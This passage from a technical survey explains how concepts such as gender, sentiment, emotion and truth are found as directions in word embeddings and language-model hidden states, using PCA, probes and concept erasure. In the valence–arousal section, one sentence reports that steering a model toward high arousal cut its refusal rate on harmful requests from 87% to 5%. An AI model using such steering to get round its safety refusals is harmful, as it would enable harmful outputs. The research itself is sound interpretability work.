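w_new = (w − (wᵀg)g) / |w − (wᵀg)g|.

Equalising applies to pairs such as "female" and "male". It gives both words the same vector outside g and places them at equal distances on either side of zero along g. If ν is the pair's midpoint without its part along g, the new vectors are

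ν + √(1 − |ν|²) g and ν − √(1 − |ν|²) g.

For example, suppose g is the first of three axes. "Female" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), "male" is (0.28, 0, 0.96) and "nurse" is (0.28, 0.96, 0). The similarity of two words is the dot product of their vectors, which for "nurse" is 0.94 with "female" and 0.08 with "male". Neutralising turns "nurse" into (0, 1, 0). Equalising turns "female" into (0.78, 0.4, 0.48) and "male" into (−0.78, 0.4, 0.48), so "nurse" now has a similarity of 0.4 to both.

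To test the result, the researchers generated analogies by searching for pairs of similar words whose difference was nearly parallel to the difference between "she" and "he". Ten crowd workers rated each analogy. The share of the top 150 analogies that a majority of workers judged to be gender stereotypes, such as "she is to nurse as he is to surgeon", fell from 19% before the change to 6% afterwards. The number of appropriate analogies, such as "queen" and "king", stayed about the same. Scores on two word-similarity benchmarks went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on an analogy benchmark remained at 57.0.

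The fall from 19% to 6% follows partly from the method itself. Equalising makes the difference between "she" and "he" lie entirely along g, and neutralised words have no component along g. Two neutralised words therefore can no longer form a high-scoring analogy with "she" and "he", even if they keep other associations.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also affect the similarity between two neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender. After the change, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations close to "softball", but they had no independent measure of how much of this indirect bias remained.

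### Gender is still recoverable

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method mostly hides gender bias. They used the original projections to select the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, excluding words like "father" that are gendered by definition. A clustering algorithm then sorted the changed vectors into two groups without labels, and the groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the original vectors. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words identified the bias of 4,000 others with 89% accuracy, compared with 98% before the change.

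A short calculation shows why so much remains. The similarity between two words w and v is

wᵀv = (wᵀg)(vᵀg) + (similarity outside g).

If two words each have a cosine of 0.08 with the gender direction g, the component that neutralising removes contributes only 0.0064 to their cosine similarity. "Nurse" therefore stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can use these neighbours to infer its former gender association. For professions, the correlation between original bias and the number of male-biased neighbours fell only from 0.75 to 0.61 after debiasing.

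### Removing more directions

One response is to remove a larger subspace. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict whether words were male-biased, female-biased or neutral, then removed the directions it used. They trained another classifier on what was left and repeated the process many times. They tested this method on GloVe vectors and compared it with removing the differences between the ten word pairs.

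| What they removed | Classifier used afterwards | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Linear | 100% |
| Differences between the ten pairs | Linear | 80.7% |
| Directions from 10 rounds | Linear | 54.4% |
| Directions from 35 rounds | Linear | 49.3% |
| Directions from 35 rounds | Small neural network | 85.0% |

The learned directions removed much more linear information about gender than the pair differences did, but they used thousands of labelled words instead of 20. After 35 rounds of removal, a linear classifier did no better than guessing, but a network with one hidden layer still identified gender most of the time. The neighbours also retained much of the bias, as their correlation with the professions' original bias fell only from 0.85 to 0.73.

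Kresin and colleagues instead removed more principal components of the pair differences. In three sets of word vectors, removing the first component reduced the average projection onto the gender direction almost to zero, which is close to true by definition because the component and the direction nearly coincide. They also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which measures whether one group of words, such as female names, is closer to a topic than another group is. WEAT scores rose and fell irregularly as they removed more components, while the words' nearest neighbours changed more and more.

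Vargas and Cotterell tested whether the gender subspace is nonlinear by using kernel PCA, which applies PCA after a nonlinear function has mapped the vectors into a higher-dimensional space. After they used ordinary PCA to remove gender from word2vec vectors, a classifier could still identify it with 70% accuracy, compared with 72% for the kernel versions. With GloVe, accuracy was 76% for ordinary PCA and 75 to 91% for the kernels. They concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption. But the comparison shows only that these nonlinear methods were no better than PCA at removing gender, since the classifier's accuracy stayed well above chance after every method.

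Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, found stronger evidence against a purely linear representation of gender. They trained nonlinear removal methods against classifiers that predicted gender from GloVe vectors. Each method reduced the average accuracy of the type of classifier it was trained against to between 49 and 75%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 97% accuracy every time. All the methods, including the linear one, roughly halved the association between gendered names and the arts or sciences on WEAT, so a method can reduce stereotyped associations even when gender remains recoverable.

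The gender information that a new classifier can recover matters to someone who wants to keep gender out of a hiring system but, as with any probe, an existing network may not use that information.

### Gender directions in language models

The method also works on hidden states, with some changes. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, applied pair-centred PCA to four language models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. They used nine of the ten original pairs, leaving out "Mary" and "John" because they planned to test the resulting direction on first names. For each pair, they averaged the hidden states of each word over the same 6,000 Wikipedia contexts, swapping one word for the other. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the contexts contribute equally to both.

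The first component explained 32 to 42% of the variance, depending on the model. With nine differences, each component would explain 11% if the variance were spread equally. In Llama-3.1-8B, the variance explained fell more gradually from one component to the next for random word pairs than for the gender pairs. The 2016 study did not include this stricter comparison.

They then tested whether the direction encoded the gender associated with 470 first names. The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier given either the full hidden state or a single projection.

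| Model | Full state | First component | Second component | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 75% | 51% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 68% | 58% | 55% |
| OLMo-7B | 77% | 81% | 55% | 56% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 66% | 71% | 49% | 56% |

A direction computed from words like "mother" and "he" generalised to names. In two models, one number per name worked better than the full hidden state, perhaps because a classifier with thousands of inputs overfits when trained on about 330 names.

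Mentioning a female-dominated occupation also moved a name's hidden state towards the female end of the direction, and mentioning a male-dominated one moved it towards the male end. To relate this to the models' behaviour, An and colleagues had them predict people's occupations from biographies in which only the first name varied. Llama-3.1-8B recognised pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones. Across occupations, the strength of this bias correlated with how closely the projection onto the direction tracked the predicted probability of the occupation (0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral). All of this evidence is correlational, and the projection missed the bias for some occupations, such as nurse, and suggested one for physicians that the predictions did not show.

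Some researchers use a classifier instead of PCA. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) tracks how a Dutch version of BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, represents gender during training. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the final hidden states of words from 60 gendered pairs and took its weight vector as the gender direction.

### A framework for comparing concept subspaces

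PCA on pairs, mean differences and classifiers can all give different gender directions. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, propose four measures for comparing them, all based on linear probes:

- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of predicting the concept from what remains after removing the subspace.
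- Purity is the error rate when predicting a different concept from inside the subspace.
- Interference is the error rate when predicting that other concept after removing the subspace.

A good subspace has high retention and purity and low leakage and interference. The researchers used separate data to estimate the subspaces, train the probes and test them. They left out ordinary PCA because it cannot target a concept chosen in advance, but included PCA on class averages, which they call centroid PCA. The covariance method uses the covariance between the hidden states and the class labels, which with two classes is the mean difference. The next table gives their results for gender in BERT's hidden states for short biographies, with profession as the other concept.

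| Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 60.3% | 99.1% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 70.0% | 25.5% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3% | 99.0% | 70.0% | 25.3% |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2% | 58.2% | 68.3% | 30.5% |
| Covariance with labels | 99.1% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 70.0% | 26.5% |
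| Best possible | 99.1% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 25.3% |

All five methods found a subspace from which gender could be read almost perfectly, but removing the subspace found by logistic regression barely affected how well gender could be read from the rest of the hidden state. A high retention score therefore does not identify a single "gender subspace".

The earlier distinction between the mean difference d and the best classifying direction W⁻¹d explains much of the pattern. Removing a direction makes the class averages coincide only if that direction is d. In the earlier example with topic variance 9, where the averages were 4 apart, removing the best classifying direction would leave them about 1.8 apart, and a new probe could use that gap. LEACE, a concept-removal method, measures the concept along the classifying direction but subtracts it along the mean difference, so it matches linear discriminant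 analysis in retention and the covariance method in leakage.

The lack of centring may also explain why centroid PCA had slightly lower purity and higher interference. Naowarat and colleagues define the method using the class averages without subtracting their overall mean. With two classes, the resulting two-dimensional subspace contains the mean difference plus an extra direction related to the overall mean. Omitting centring preserves the gender direction in the pair method, but in centroid PCA the mean difference would remain after centring, so omitting it only adds a direction that is not about gender.

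The differences were larger with a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions. Linear probes recovered gender with 74% accuracy from the centroid PCA subspace, compared with 96% from both the LEACE subspace and the full hidden state. Leakage rose to 67% for centroid PCA and 69% for LEACE. LEACE guarantees that linear probes cannot recover gender from the data used to compute it, but this guarantee does not extend to new data. All the probes are linear, so the measures do not rule out nonlinear recovery.

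Subspaces generalized less well to new data in HuBERT, a speech model. Researchers computed a subspace for speaker identity from 40 people and tested it on 40 others. Retention with LEACE was 49%, compared with 80% for the full hidden state. Using 1,172 speakers and 500 dimensions raised it to 77%, but the subspace then contained much more information about speech sounds.

The measures are also asymmetric. Profession is hard to predict from BERT's gender subspace, as expected, since one or two dimensions cannot easily separate 28 professions. But a probe could predict gender with 99% accuracy from the profession subspace found by centroid PCA. Some professions have many more women than others, so their average hidden states probably differ in gender as well as profession, and PCA on the averages captures both differences.

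## Sentiment: the first component of emotional words in context

Researchers can look for gender by comparing paired words, but most positive words have no exact negative counterpart. To look for sentiment (how positive or negative a text is), they can instead run PCA on the hidden states of positive and negative inputs together. The first component represents sentiment only if nothing else produces more variance, which can happen when the network has learned to judge only sentiment or when the inputs differ in little else.

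### Recurrent networks that keep a running total

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network updates a single hidden state with each word it reads. The researchers ran PCA on the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the top two or three components explained about 90% of the variance. The states of untrained networks spread over many more dimensions.

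In a plot of the first two components, the hidden state starts near the centre and moves as the network reads. Words like "amazing" push it towards one end and words like "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly move it. Its position therefore works as a running total of the evidence about sentiment.

To keep a running total, the network must hold its position between informative words. The researchers tested this by searching for fixed points, which are states h* that the network's update rule F leaves almost unchanged when there is no input:

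h* ≈ F(h*, 0).

They found about 500, spread along a curve that was close to a straight line and pointed the same way as the weights that produce the network's answer. This arrangement is called a line attractor. Near a fixed point, one can approximate the update as

Δh_t = J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t,

where Δh is the state's displacement from the fixed point, x_t is the vector for the current word, and the two matrices J contain the derivatives of F. A displacement along an eigenvector of J_rec shrinks by a factor |λ| with each word, so it lasts for roughly τ = 1/|ln |λ|| words.

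The slowest direction had a time constant τ of about 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of about 100 words. Over an average Yelp review of about 175 words, a displacement along the slowest direction keeps e^(−0.175) ≈ 84% of its size, compared with 17% along the next two. The slowest direction was also aligned with the line of fixed points, so the network stores sentiment along the same line that PCA had revealed.

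Adding up words ignores their order, so this mechanism cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". Word order may matter little for accuracy, though. The Yelp network was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a simple classifier that ignores word order. On IMDB film reviews, the simple classifier beat all the recurrent networks. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used an artificial task in which "not" affected the next four words and "extremely" the next one. The trained network again had a line attractor, along with fast-fading directions associated with these two words.

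One component is enough here because there are only two classes. According to *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), recurrent networks that sort texts into N classes typically accumulate evidence in N − 1 dimensions, so three classes need a plane.

### The first component of film-review adjectives

A general language model represents much more than sentiment, so *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) used a controlled dataset. Every prompt was a short review, "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb] it", followed by "This movie is" for the model to complete. The adjective and verb were either both positive, such as "incredible" and "enjoyed", or both negative, such as "horrible" and "hated". The researchers used 55 adjectives to find a sentiment direction and kept 30 others for testing.

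The sentiment direction is the first principal component of the residual-stream states at the adjective. The text before the adjective is the same in every prompt, and the models process text from left to right, so these states differ only because of the adjective.

They compared PCA with four other methods. The mean difference and logistic regression use sentiment labels. Without labels, 2-means sorts the states into two clusters and takes the direction from one cluster's centre to the other's. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction by training on the results of swaps. The next table compares the directions in GPT-2 small, with cosines and token accuracy from the first layer.

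| Method | Cosine with PCA | Accuracy on extreme tokens | Negated words that switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 1 | 81% | 78% |
| Mean difference | 0.946 | 80% | 89% |
| 2-means | 0.880 | 78% | 96% |
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 89% | 100% |
| DAS | 0.799 | 86% | 96% |

A random direction had a cosine of only 0.012 with the PCA direction, so Tigges and colleagues interpret the five directions as noisy estimates of the same one. However, a cosine of 0.946 is an angle of 19 degrees, and 0.799 is an angle of 37 degrees.

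For the accuracy test, the researchers projected tokens from ordinary web text onto each direction and sampled from the highest and lowest 0.1%. GPT-4 labelled each token as positive, neutral or negative, with only a cursory human check. The score is the share of sampled tokens whose label matched the end of the direction they came from. It covers only the extremes, and most tokens between them were neutral.

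The negation test used 27 examples such as "You never fail". At layer 1, the state at a word like "fail" lies on the negative side, but by layer 10 it has usually moved to the positive side. The coordinate therefore reflects the word's context as well as its usual meaning.

### Similar directions with different effects

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether the directions affect Pythia-1.4B's output. They swapped the coordinate along each direction between prompts of opposite sentiment and measured the logit difference, which is the model's average score for positive continuations such as "great" minus its average score for negative ones such as "terrible". A shift of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it moved the logit difference to the other prompt's value. The flip rate is the share of prompt pairs in which the logit difference changed sign.

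They used directions computed from the template to repeat the test on phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of real film reviews.

| Direction | Shift, template | Flips, template | Shift, real reviews | Flips, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| 2-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Mean difference | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
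| Logistic regression | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 109.8% | 100% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The first component clearly affects the output, but it has the smallest effect of the five directions on real reviews. Each figure comes from the best layer for that method, so all of them are somewhat optimistic. The flip rates for the template are all multiples of 1/22, so that test may have had as few as 22 pairs. If so, the results for PCA and the mean difference differ by only two pairs.

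Flip rates also exaggerate differences between methods. If two prompts have equal and opposite logit differences, the sign changes only once the shift passes 50%. The average shift on real reviews is 47% with DAS, so many pairs pass 50%, but few do with PCA, which averages 17.8%.

Simple geometry shows how directions that look alike can have such different effects. Let δ be the difference between the two hidden states, and suppose that the output responds to changes along a direction r. Swapping the whole state changes the output in proportion to rᵀδ. Swapping only the coordinate along a unit vector u changes it in proportion to (rᵀu)(uᵀδ). As a share of the full effect, this is

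cos(u, r) cos(u, δ) / cos(r, δ).

Suppose r lies 34 degrees from δ. A direction halfway between them has 110% of the full effect, while a direction 20 degrees from δ on the side away from r has 67%. Yet the cosine between these two directions is 0.80, about the same as between the PCA and DAS directions in GPT-2 small.

These angles are only an illustration, since the published cosines and swaps come from different models, but they show why DAS can exceed 100%. DAS can choose a direction between the one in which the inputs differ and the one to which the output responds. PCA uses no information about r, and variation among adjectives of the same sentiment can also pull its first component away from δ.

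As on RAVEL and MIB, DAS benefits from training on the kind of swap that the test measures, but this training can lead to overfitting. Giving DAS more than one dimension did not noticeably increase the shift on the template, and it reduced the shift on real reviews from 47.0% to 42.8% with two dimensions and 35.9% with three.

### Sentiment at commas and neutral nouns

The models also store sentiment at tokens that have no sentiment of their own. In GPT-2 small, some attention heads copy sentiment from the adjective and verb to the second "movie" in the template, and later heads read it from there. Tigges and colleagues found this by replacing the outputs of individual heads, without using a sentiment direction.

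The researchers studied the role of commas in Pythia-2.8B using short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. The model had to predict whether one of them would feel "excited" or "nervous" about a gala. The researchers replaced the information that attention heads read from the phrases about parties with information from a story with the preferences reversed. They kept the attention patterns fixed so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens.

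Replacing the phrases and their commas reduced the logit difference by 75%. Replacing only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and replacing only the commas by 37%. In a version with full stops, punctuation mattered more when more irrelevant text followed it. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the preceding phrases when no irrelevant text followed, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens followed. These experiments replaced all the information at a position, so they did not depend on PCA or any other method of finding a direction.

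The researchers removed information from Pythia-2.8B and measured how well it still classified the sentiment of real reviews. They used only reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly.

| What they removed | How they found the direction | Fall in logit difference | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction at every token | DAS | 71% | 38 points |
| Sentiment direction at commas only | DAS | 18% | 18 points |
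| Whole state at commas, replaced by an average | None needed | 17% | 19 points |
| Random directions at every token | Random choice | Under 1% | Under 1 point |

Accuracy started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%, so the 38-point loss is 76% of the model's advantage over guessing. Removing the direction at commas alone accounts for nearly half of that loss. It did about as much damage as replacing the whole state at the commas, which suggests that most of the information the model uses from commas for this task lies along that direction. None of these experiments used PCA, so they don't show how much of the information at commas the first component would capture.

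Other models may rely less on punctuation. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the states of some tokens to zero to see which ones the answers depended on. Full stops and question marks were both necessary and sufficient for good performance in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in a DeepSeek model and none in Gemma.

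This was a reasoning task, so sentiment might behave differently. The example also ends in a question mark, which may matter in GPT-2's last layers only because the model computes its answer there. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports that deleting punctuation and common function words from the input consistently lowers performance. This is weaker evidence about where a model stores information, because deletion also changes the text.

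### What a shared sentiment direction leaves out

Tigges and colleagues ask whether their sentiment direction is universal or "merely the first principal component of directions used across different sentiment tasks". Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, studied this by varying tone and audience. They took 221 events, such as a restaurant changing the time of a reservation, and had GPT-4o describe each one with a good and a bad outcome. GPT-4o wrote each version in four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and for four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), giving 3,536 texts.

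For each event and style, they subtracted the hidden state of the negative text from that of the positive one. The shared sentiment direction was the average of these differences over the training events, not a principal component. On new events in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average differences for tone and audience had median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 with this direction. But in individual pairs of texts, the direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, so removing it left 83 to 91% of the length.

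Averaging explains how both results can be true. Suppose every difference has length 1, with 0.5 along the shared direction and 0.87 in a random perpendicular direction, so that the shared direction accounts for 25% of each difference's squared length. Averaging 132 differences (33 test events in four tones) shrinks the random part to about 0.87/√132 ≈ 0.08, so the average has a cosine of 0.99 with the shared direction. A sentiment direction can therefore be very stable across datasets while accounting for only a small part of the difference between any particular positive text and its negative version.

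Du and colleagues could predict a text pair's tone from the remainder more accurately than with shuffled labels, so the remainder was not just noise. They averaged the remainders for each tone, centred the four averages and computed their singular value decomposition, which amounts to PCA on the averages. The first two of the three possible components held 92 to 95% of the variance between tones. For audiences, the first two held 90 to 92%.

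Du and colleagues also changed the tone of Llama's output by adding a tone vector to its hidden states. GPT-4o judged that the result matched the target tone better than control outputs in 92.8% of comparisons, and 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. But they computed the tone vectors from differences between tones, averaged over positive and negative texts, so the experiment shows that the model uses tone but does not test whether it uses the way tone changes the difference between positive and negative texts. In another test, they erased the tone and audience subspaces from the recorded differences but did not run the model on the edited states.

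### Valence and arousal

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how activated the person is). Anger and sadness are both unpleasant, but anger has higher arousal. Sentiment corresponds roughly to valence. Several studies from 2026 used PCA to test whether valence and arousal both appear when the inputs cover many emotions.

For *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), van der Ben, Baur and colleagues had two language models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, write nine stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. They averaged the hidden states for each emotion. To remove general properties of stories, they subtracted the part of each average that lay along the top principal components of 40 neutral stories. They then ran PCA on the 171 resulting vectors and compared the coordinates with human ratings of the emotion words.

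At the best layer, the first component's correlation with valence was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the stories. The second component's correlation with arousal never exceeded 0.21 on stories written by Apertus, but on stories written by Gemma it reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma. Since both models showed this difference, the weak correlation on Apertus's stories may come from the stories more than from the models.

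The first component did not represent valence at every layer. In Gemma, on the stories written by Apertus, its correlation with valence fell from its peak to almost zero by layer 18 of 42, although the overall arrangement of the emotions changed little. A later component may still have represented valence.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, searched more than one component. They took 211,225 text samples labelled with 27 emotions, kept only those with a single emotion label, and subtracted the average hidden state of neutral texts from the average for each emotion. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first component alone correlated at up to 0.89 with the model's own valence ratings of the emotion words, but no single component correlated above 0.54 with arousal. A regression on several components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal.

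The regression results need an independent check because they rest on only 27 emotions. With so few points, an ordinary regression of random ratings on ten components would typically give a correlation of about 0.6 between its predictions and the ratings it was fitted to. When Sun and colleagues applied their axes to 44,728 English words, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The arousal correlation may be lower partly because isolated words give little information about arousal.

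They also steered the model along each axis and had another model rate its text on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering towards positive valence raised the valence rating by 0.75, and steering towards negative valence lowered it by 0.73. Steering towards high arousal raised the arousal rating by 0.50 and barely affected valence. But steering towards positive valence raised the arousal rating almost as much, by 0.49. People also tend to rate strongly pleasant and unpleasant words as more arousing than neutral ones, so this overlap may come from language itself.

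Increasing arousal also reduced the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", and words typical of compliance, such as "sure", lie in different parts of the valence–arousal plane.

Other analyses find similar but less clear patterns. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that the second component of emotional hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B resembles dominance, or perceived control, and that many components blend several properties. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) used multidimensional scaling, which arranges points in a plane to preserve the distances between them. The emotions formed a V, with neutral ones at the point and positive and negative ones along the arms. Their layout matched human ratings of valence and arousal at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B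 and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computed vectors for six emotions in models that process both text and images, using stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images. The first component explained 30 to 46% of the variance between the six vectors, compared with 20% if all five possible components explained equal shares. It followed human valence ratings fairly consistently, while the second component's match with arousal depended on the source of the images or stories. With only six emotions, however, two unrelated sets of ratings would have a correlation beyond ±0.81 about 5% of the time.

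The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31 with each other, but adding either one while a model processed an image of a face increased the model's likelihood of naming that emotion by a similar amount. This is the reverse of what happened with PCA and DAS. Vectors can have similar effects despite a low cosine if they share a component along the direction that affects the output. For example, if two unit vectors each have a cosine of 0.5 with that direction, and their remaining parts are perpendicular, they have equal effects but a cosine of only 0.25 with each other.

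## Truthfulness: true and false statements in the top components

A word like "horrible" expresses sentiment by itself, but no single word in "The city of Chicago is in Canada" makes the statement false. A network can represent the falsehood only after combining several words and using facts learned in training. Truth is therefore harder to find than sentiment, and is easily confused with simpler properties of a sentence.

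Marks and Tegmark published their study in 2023 and revised it in 2024, and much of the later work builds on their datasets and methods. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their controlled datasets covered statements about cities, Spanish translations, comparisons of numbers, negations, and pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". They also tested on three less controlled collections of factual claims.

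### Locating and plotting the states

Marks and Tegmark used the copying experiment described earlier to choose which states to study. The prompt had two solved examples and ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and the replacement states came from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the states at the city's name had an effect, probably because they encode the city. Replacing those at the end of the prompt also had an effect, because they already encode the answer. A third group of states with an effect was between these, at the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark interpreted it as encoding whether the whole statement is true. The 70B model had such a group for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish translations.

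The PCA plots leave out the solved examples and use the state at the full stop, which avoids the clustering by last word described earlier. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements from the controlled datasets separated in the plane of the top two components. The first component of the city statements also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including less controlled ones.

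The clean plots depended on careful dataset design. The number comparisons used only numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, because with a wider range the size of the numbers accounted for more variance than truth did and dominated the top components. In the 7B model, even these statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

Marks and Tegmark used PCA only to display this structure. To get the directions they tested on new statements and in interventions, they used mean differences, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method described below.

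### Two features behind one label

The direction that separated true from false statements sometimes differed between datasets. In the 13B model, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" statements were opposite, so the true statements of one dataset lay towards the same side as the false statements of the other. In the 70B model, the two datasets separated in a common direction. For city statements and their negations, the directions were opposite in the 13B model's early layers, at right angles around layer 12, and the same in later layers.

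Marks and Tegmark suggest that two features produce these patterns. One tracks truth, and the other might track close association between the things a statement mentions. "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention the same two associated places. Association is therefore positively correlated with truth in the original statements and negatively correlated with it in the negated ones.

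To make the explanation precise, suppose truth moves a hidden state by α in either direction along one axis, and association moves it by β along a perpendicular axis.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | (α, β) | (−α, −β) |
| Negated statements | (α, −β) | (−α, β) |

The mean difference is 2(α, β) for the original statements and 2(α, −β) for the negated ones. The cosine of the angle between them is

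(α² − β²)/(α² + β²).

This is close to −1 when association is much stronger than truth, 0 when they are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth is much stronger. An increase in α relative to β as the network processed the statement would explain the change across layers.

If we pool the two datasets in equal numbers, association cancels and the mean difference becomes 2(α, 0). Adding negated city statements to the training data did make probes generalise better, mostly because they became more accurate on negated Spanish statements. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also helped, although neither contains the word "not". The cancellation doesn't help PCA on the pooled data, because PCA ranks the two axes by variance. Its first component is therefore association whenever β is larger than α and other variation is small.

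### Truth or probable text

Negated statements also help to distinguish true text from probable text. The correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. For statements about Spanish translations, it was stronger, at 0.95 and −0.89. The correlation is negative for negated statements because after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country.

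Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on their nonfactual text with likely and unlikely endings. These probes classified Spanish translations well but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be improbable. Probability therefore cannot explain why probes trained on both original and negated statements classify both correctly. But it could explain much of the first component of a single dataset without negations, where truth, association and probability nearly coincide.

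To test whether the directions affect the output, the researchers added them to the hidden states of false statements and subtracted them from those of true ones. All the test statements were Spanish translations, which none of the training sets contained. In the table, 0 means that the model's answers did not change, and 1 means that it labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it normally labels false ones.

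| Training statements | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
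| Cities and negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The mean difference usually had the largest effect, although all three methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Part of its advantage may come from its larger shift. The researchers scaled each shift so that, measured along the probe's own direction, it moved the average false statement to the average true one. If a probe's direction is at an angle φ to the mean difference d, the shift has length |d| cos φ, so at 60 degrees it is half as long as d.

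The last row casts some doubt on the claim that the interventions act on truth. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, made the 13B model treat false statements as true almost as effectively as the direction from city statements. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability correlate strongly in the Spanish dataset. Repeating the interventions on the negated Spanish statements would help show whether they act on truth or on probability.

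### The two-dimensional truth subspace

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an explicit model. They used six topics, each with original and negated statements, and took hidden states from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. For a statement on topic i, they approximate the hidden state as

h ≈ μᵢ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μᵢ is the mean for that set of statements, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for original statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, while t_P points from false to true for original statements and from true to false for negated ones. A least-squares fit gives both vectors, using the labels.

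The product τp is 1 for true original statements and false negated ones. These are the statements that link things that belong together, so on these data "association" describes the direction t_P as well as "truth that depends on negation" does. True and false number comparisons separated only along t_G.

PCA recovered nearly the same plane. Bürger and colleagues centred each dataset, averaged its true and false statements separately, and ran PCA on the averages. After centring, the two averages for a dataset are exact opposites, so the calculation is the same as for the gender pairs. With original statements only, the first component explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 17% if six differences were spread equally over six dimensions. With negated statements included, the top two components explained more than 60%, again compared with 17% for an equal spread. The first component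 was about 30 degrees from t_G (cosine 0.87), and the second was about 22 degrees from t_P (cosine 0.93).

Statements joined by "and" or "or" added no large third component. When the researchers removed t_G and t_P from the training data, a direction trained on original and negated statements no longer generalised, but adding statements joined by "and" to the training data restored its ability to classify compound statements. True and false city statements also remained separable, which suggests that there are features specific to each topic. A component can therefore help to classify statements even if it is too small to stand out in a plot of explained variance.

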